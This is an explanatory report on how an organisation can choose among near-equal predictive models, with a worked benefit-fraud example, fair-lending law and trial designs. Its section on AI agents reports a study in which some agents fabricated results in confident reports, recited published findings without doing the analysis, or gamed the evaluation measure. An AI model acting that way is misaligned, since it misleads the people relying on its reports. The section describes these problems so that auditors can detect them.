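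Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the people assigned to human oversight to have the competence, authority and support to do it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by a practitioner for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that companies offer an organisational chart as evidence of this oversight. This is one person's impression and comes without a sample. A chart can show only who has the job, not whether that person meets the requirements.

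*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses testing whether overseers are effective, as an alternative to using a checklist. Such tests cost more and have to suit each workplace, so a regulator is unlikely to run them for every system. It could run them for a few high-stakes systems by adding known errors to old cases and counting how many the overseers catch.

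A record of what happened to each model sent for review would be more useful. The published results of the British and Australian surveys do not include the number of models that reviewers rejected or changed. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because a bank whose validators approve every model may have excellent developers or timid validators. A supervisor could find out which by having its own experts check a sample of approved models for faults, much as the state auditors did with New York's 32 companies.

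## How an organisation can review its choice of model

None of the rules in the previous section sets out a full procedure for choosing among near-equal models, but an organisation can put one together from published methods in eight steps. Nobody has tested the steps together, and some have more support than others.

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| State the decision and the simplest alternative | Custom, plus retrospective evidence such as Wisconsin's |
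| Fix the measures before seeing results | Experiments with analysts who chose afterwards |
| Keep all near-equal candidates | Mathematics and experiments |
| Compare them by group and by person | Retrospective studies of deployed models |
| Ask for the reasons behind the decision policy | Argument and custom |
| Test the winner on fresh data or in a pilot | Mathematics, simulation and a few pilots |
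| Record who chose and why | Custom |
| Set triggers for reopening the choice | Custom, plus evidence that models get worse |

The people who do this need what US bank regulators call effective challenge, which includes enough standing to get a model changed.

### Before anyone sees a ranking

An organisation starts a review by stating plainly what it has to decide. The benefit agency has to decide which 50,000 of next year's million claims its staff will investigate. It also names the simplest alternative, such as the current process, a random sample or a score based on a few facts, and then tests it alongside the other candidates. Wisconsin would have had to build a simpler model to learn how much its 40-odd inputs added.

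Next, the agency writes down its performance measures, the groups it will compare, and how small a difference counts as a tie. If it leaves this until later, people will already have a favourite model when they argue about the margin. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how US lenders check models for discrimination. Lenders nearly always decided case by case how much performance they would give up to narrow a gap between groups.

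One interviewee described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a standard measure if the original scored 0.50. The same person asked why a lender that lets performance drop by 2.5% or 5% before retraining a model would not accept a smaller drop to reduce discrimination. The two cases differ because retraining costs money, but it is fair to ask this of anyone who treats a small difference in performance as decisive.

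The agency then keeps every candidate within the margin, which gives it a sample of the Rashomon set. It should vary the training data between candidates, which matters more than the number of candidates. In another test by Frohnapfel and colleagues, on artificial data, 200 decision trees trained on random resamples revealed more of the true disagreement than 10,000 trees trained on the same records. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different types of model as well as versions of one type.

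### Three models in a near-tie

Suppose the agency tests three models on 20,000 past claims. Officers have checked all the claims and found 200 wrong. Seasonal workers made 2,000 of the claims, including 40 of the wrong ones. Each model flags 1,000 claims. All the figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught | 120 | 119 | 118 |
| Correct claims flagged | 880 | 881 | 882 |
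| Flag rate for seasonal workers with correct claims | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Flag rate for other people with correct claims | 2.7% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Share of seasonal workers' flags that are right | 7% | 12% | 9% |
| Overpayments found | £180,000 | £150,000 | £148,000 |
| Facts used about each claim | 140 | 140 | 12 |

Model A ranks first. Suppose it catches 16 wrong claims that C misses, and C catches 14 that A misses. A then leads C by two claims, but the standard error of the difference is √30, or about 5.5 claims, so the lead is very weak evidence that A is better. At the same rates, the agency would need about 600,000 test claims for the lead to reach two standard errors.

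The models differ much more clearly in their errors on seasonal workers. A wrongly flags 392 of them and B wrongly flags 196, a gap far too large to be chance. The reviewers would ask the developers what causes it. Seasonal workers' claims are wrong about twice as often as other people's, so a good model may flag more of them. But only 7% of A's flags on seasonal workers are right, which is below the 10% needed to break even if catching one error is worth nine needless investigations. One possible cause is that A counts any change in monthly income as a sign of error.

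The reviewers also compare the models person by person.

| Models that flag the claim | Claims | Wrong claims | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 450 | 95 | 21% |
| Two | 450 | 28 | 6% |
| One | 750 | 16 | 2% |
| None | 18,350 | 61 | 0.3% |

For 1,200 people, the choice of model could determine whether the agency investigates them. The table also gives the agency reason to question its policy of investigating 1,000 claims, which may simply be the number it has staff for. If each wrong claim caught earns nine points and each correct claim flagged loses one, A scores 200, B 190 and C 180. Investigating only the 450 claims that all three models flag would score 500, so changing the policy would gain much more than changing the model. A stricter threshold on A alone might do equally well, so the agency should test that too.

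Other questions about the policy need no data. The reviewers would ask whether payments continue during an investigation, how long investigations usually take, and who decided both.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A less discriminatory algorithm serves an organisation's purpose about as well as the original but has a smaller gap between groups, for example in how many applicants it refuses. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that such algorithms are possible because different models can perform almost equally well.

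Most of the lenders' staff interviewed by Black and colleagues reported a "drop-one" search, in which they remove one input at a time and retrain the model. This takes little computation, but it can fail when several inputs carry the same information, such as when a lender removes the postcode but keeps the distance to the nearest branch. A few firms instead build thousands of candidate models with different designs, then choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the original's. The interviews don't show how much either method narrows the gaps in practice.

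A search could go on forever, because the next model might always be fairer. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for when to stop. If training another model costs *c* and reducing the gap between groups by one unit is worth *b*, the developer stops when the expected reduction from one more model is no more than *c*/*b*. For example, if each model costs £500 to train and test, and the developer values a reduction of one percentage point at £50,000, it would stop once it expects the next model to narrow the gap by 0.01 percentage points or less.

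The developer can't know the expected reduction exactly, so the method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit that is very probably correct. The developer can show this limit to a court or an internal compliance team. On several credit and housing datasets, the gain from each further model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten. The developer may have to train more models than that to prove the gain is so small.

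The limit applies only to repeating one training procedure. It can't show whether a different target or better data would help more, and Hays and colleagues describe their method as one part of a larger search. The model that looks fairest on the test data may also be ahead partly by chance, so the agency should measure the gap again on new claims.

Searching for alternative models takes staff time as well as computing. Many lenders keep data on race and sex away from the people who build models, because using it could count as discrimination. A second team tests the models for gaps between groups. One engineer told Black and colleagues that model builders could be told to change a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it. Some firms are now moving building and testing into one team, which finishes the best-performing model before testing it for gaps.

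### The US legal position

US law has given lenders a strong reason to search for less discriminatory models. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can be liable for a policy that looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others, unless the policy has a business justification and no less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine in lending. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act with effect from 21 July 2026. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

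The Act itself has not changed, and Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that it prohibits disparate impact. Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes one in the District of Columbia. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them.

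New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rules in December 2025. In employment cases, the complainant must show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025). The rules can instead require the respondent, such as a lender, to prove that no such alternative exists, according to Mayer Brown's *New Jersey Issues Disparate Impact Regulations* (2025). The first source says this stricter approach applies to housing and housing finance. A mortgage lender in New Jersey therefore has good reason to document its search for less discriminatory alternatives.

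Searches may become rarer elsewhere. Lenders' staff told Black and colleagues that regulators' examinations were a much stronger reason for this work than private lawsuits were. One said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

### Sending contested cases to people

An organisation can keep several models, called an ensemble, instead of choosing one, and act on a prediction only when the models agree. When they disagree, the ensemble abstains and a person decides the case.

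Lockfisch and colleagues tested ensembles of two, five and ten networks on their medical images, and allowed a prediction only if every member agreed. In most of the tests, two ensembles contradicted each other less often than two single models did, and their predictions were more often right. However, images on which the members disagreed got no prediction. For two of the four network designs, ensembles were generally less consistent on the small set of breast ultrasound images. Ensembles also could not catch errors that all the networks shared, which were especially noticeable on the chest X-rays.

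The benefit agency would have the same difficulties. The 61 wrong claims that no model flags would stay hidden. The 1,200 contested claims in 20,000 would become 60,000 in a million, which is more than the 50,000 investigations the agency has staff for. The agency would need a quicker check for contested claims, such as looking at payroll records that the models didn't have.

Haghighat and colleagues propose reconciling the models instead. Their main method finds the two models that disagree most, checks which one does worse on held-out cases where they disagree, and corrects that one. It repeats this until little disagreement is left. They report that this greatly reduces disagreement while keeping accuracy competitive. But the method can't correct errors that all the models share, and it removes disagreement that a reviewer could have used as a warning.

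An optional step in the approach would be risky for a benefit agency. If a recorded outcome strongly contradicts the models' average prediction, the step treats the record as an error and can reverse it in the training data. Some of those records would correctly mark wrong claims that every model missed, so an officer should reopen the files before anyone changes the records.

### Trial running and champion–challenger tests

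In a trial run, often called shadow or silent running, the new model scores live cases but staff don't see the scores. This can reveal missing data, an unmanageable number of alarms or a drop in accuracy before anyone gets hurt. The comparison of Epic's two sepsis models was similar, except that the old version ran silently. A silent run can't show how staff would respond to the scores or whether people would be better off.

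Selective labels are a problem here too. If model A decides which claims are investigated and model B runs without affecting decisions, the agency doesn't learn whether the claims that only B flags are wrong. It has to investigate a random sample of those claims, and some claims that neither model flags.

In a champion–challenger test, a long-standing practice in credit scoring, an agency uses its existing model (the champion) for most cases and a new one (the challenger) for a random share, perhaps 10%. The challenger's scores affect decisions, so the agency can compare what happens to people under each model. It also knows the probability that a case was assigned to each model, so it can use inverse probability weighting (IPW) later.

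Such a test may still not show which of two closely matched models is better. About 12.0% of A's flags are correct, compared with 11.8% of C's. To detect that difference at two standard errors, the agency would need over 200,000 investigations for each model. But a few hundred seasonal workers in each group would be enough to confirm that A flags about twice as many of them as B does. Harm to a group can therefore be much easier to measure than the small difference in performance that ranked one model first.

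Before starting either kind of trial, the agency should decide how long to run the trial and what result would make it stop early, so that it can act on a bad result as Amsterdam did.

### Checking work by AI agents

An organisation can ask AI agents to build and rank hundreds of candidate models, but it then has to check whether the agents did the work they reported and whether the top score reflects real predictive ability. In early runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents wrote confident reports with made-up results, and others repeated published findings from memory instead of analysing the data. To catch these problems, an auditor needs the code and its output as well as the report.

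How often the study's AI auditor rejected a run depended on both the model and its instructions. The auditor rejected 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs when the instructions were neutral and 48% when they strongly encouraged a search for supporting results. For Qwen3 Coder, the figures were 29% and 84%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact instructions along with the code and data. They also caution that nobody has settled how best to evaluate an AI auditor.

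Some other checks are standard practice in machine learning. The most important is for the agency to score the models with its own code on a final test set that the agents can't read. If an agent reports that its model catches 150 of 200 wrong claims, but the model catches only 118 of 200 in the hidden set, the agent has overfitted its model or gamed the measure.

The hidden set won't reveal every fault in a model. A model may use a field that officers fill in only after they find an error, such as the start date of a repayment plan. It would then score very well on past claims, including hidden ones, but fail on new claims, where the field is still empty. A reviewer should ask when each input becomes available. A silent run on new claims would also expose the fault.

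The agency should log every attempt, because the best of 500 models will look better than it is. It should also limit how often agents can test models on the hidden set, because repeated tests on the same data can lead to overfitting even if each step looks sound.

Finally, an organisation can have fresh agents repeat an analysis from its written description. Bertran and colleagues did this with one human team's analysis of the red-card data, and the new estimates clustered around the original. Widely scattered estimates would have meant that the description left out choices that mattered.

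### Defending, recording and reopening the choice

The agency could defend any of the three models in the example. The argument for A is that it found £30,000 more in overpayments than B, equivalent to £1.5 million across a million claims. The reviewers would ask whether a few large claims account for the difference, and test the difference again on new data. The agency would also have to justify flagging one in five of the seasonal workers whose claims are correct, or make their checks quick and keep paying them in the meantime.

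Choosing B would halve the needless investigations of seasonal workers and miss only one more wrong claim than A. The agency would have to admit that about 200 other people with correct claims would be flagged instead. C catches two fewer wrong claims than A, but it uses only 12 facts, so an officer could tell claimants which ones led to the flag, and they could correct any that were wrong. No one can use the data to decide between these reasons, so whoever is responsible for the benefit system should choose.

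The record should name that person and include the full comparison, the margin within which models counted as tied, the reasons for the choice and any objections. One lender's representative told Black and colleagues that the firm documented its searches to show regulators "we've done our homework". Such a record proves that somebody looked at alternatives, but not that the search was thorough.

The agency should also write down what would make it reconsider its choice of model, since the people who chose the model will later have a reason to defend it. Triggers could include a quarter in which fewer than 10% of flags are correct, a flag rate for seasonal workers above an agreed limit, a change in benefit rules, or a fixed date.

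Regularly checking a random sample of unflagged claims would help, but small samples reveal only large changes. With model A, about 4 in every 1,000 unflagged claims are wrong. If a sample of 1,000 contained 6 wrong claims, the difference could easily be due to chance, whereas 15 would be good evidence that something had changed.

### What a review costs

Delay can do more harm than choosing the second-best model. Suppose 8% of the agency's current investigations find a wrong claim, compared with about 12% under any of the three models. With 50,000 investigations a year, the agency would miss about 160 more wrong claims for each month of delay. Model A would find only about 100 more than model C in a whole year. Reviewers who spend a month choosing between them should have a better reason than the ranking, such as the effect on seasonal workers. A deadline would help, as would starting a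 small trial while the review continues.

Reviewers also have biases. They may notice seasonal workers because a union speaks for them and overlook carers, who have no such organisation. They may favour a model that their own colleagues built. The agency can choose in advance which groups to consider, hide who built each model, and have reviewers write down their judgements before they discuss them. These precautions are sensible, but no study described here has tested whether they improve the choice of model.

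When models nearly tie, managers can also pick whichever one suits them. Black and colleagues found that a lender's business side usually made the final decision, and that its executives could reject a fairer model as not worth the cost. A benefit agency's managers could likewise choose the model that makes their savings target easiest to reach and call it a technical decision. Fixed measures and a published comparison make this harder. If nobody can give a good reason to prefer one of the remaining models, the agency could draw lots between them, which would at least prevent anyone from choosing for undisclosed reasons.
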